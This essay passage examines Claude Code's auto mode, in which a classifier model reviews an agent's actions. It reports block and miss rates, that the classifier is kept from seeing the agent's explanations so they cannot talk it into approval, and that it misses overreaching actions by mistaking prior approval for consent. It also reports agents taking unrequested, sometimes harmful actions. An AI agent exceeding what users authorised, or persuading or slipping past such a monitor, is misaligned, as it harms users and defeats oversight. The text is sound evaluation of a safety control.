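Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, a second model acts as a classifier and decides whether each potentially harmful action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

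1. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the user's project, go ahead without a check.
2. For most other actions, the classifier looks at the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's own explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision.
3. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job, or it asks the user.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually.

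The user may never hear about a block, so a block is not in itself a deferral. The classifier now makes most of the decisions that users used to make.

Anthropic has a strong argument for the change. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the paid testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work.

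The test with paid testers used commands that almost anyone would refuse on a careful reading, so it shows that the classifier is better at noticing danger but not how well the classifier matches users on contested actions.

On those, the classifier applies Anthropic's view of what counts as permission. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to clean up branches (parallel versions of a project) doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. This is close to how the ten models treated unrequested actions in DelegationBench, and stricter than the three students were. It is a sensible default if deletions are hard to undo, but the agent will sometimes do less than the user meant.

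The first published test cases came from Anthropic's own staff. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 actions that had gone too far, usually because it wrongly treated something the user had said or approved as consent to the action. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Employees of an AI company, like computer science students, are also an unusual group of annotators. An action that an Anthropic engineer considers routine might alarm someone who has just started to program.

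The instructions on how to read permission are the same for everyone, but users can edit which places the agent may trust, which actions the classifier blocks and which exceptions it allows. Administrators can set the mode for a whole organisation. The default sometimes overrides users' written rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without the agent asking first, but auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules because they would let almost any command skip the classifier.

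Anthropic can reasonably reply that many people wrote those rules to escape constant questions, not because they wanted an agent with no limits, and that they can still switch to another mode. But a company could use the same reply to set aside almost any preference it considers unwise. To find out whether the default suits users, Anthropic could show them some of the classifier's closest decisions at the end of a session, both blocked and allowed, and ask which ones they would have wanted to make themselves. The list would have to be short enough for people to read.
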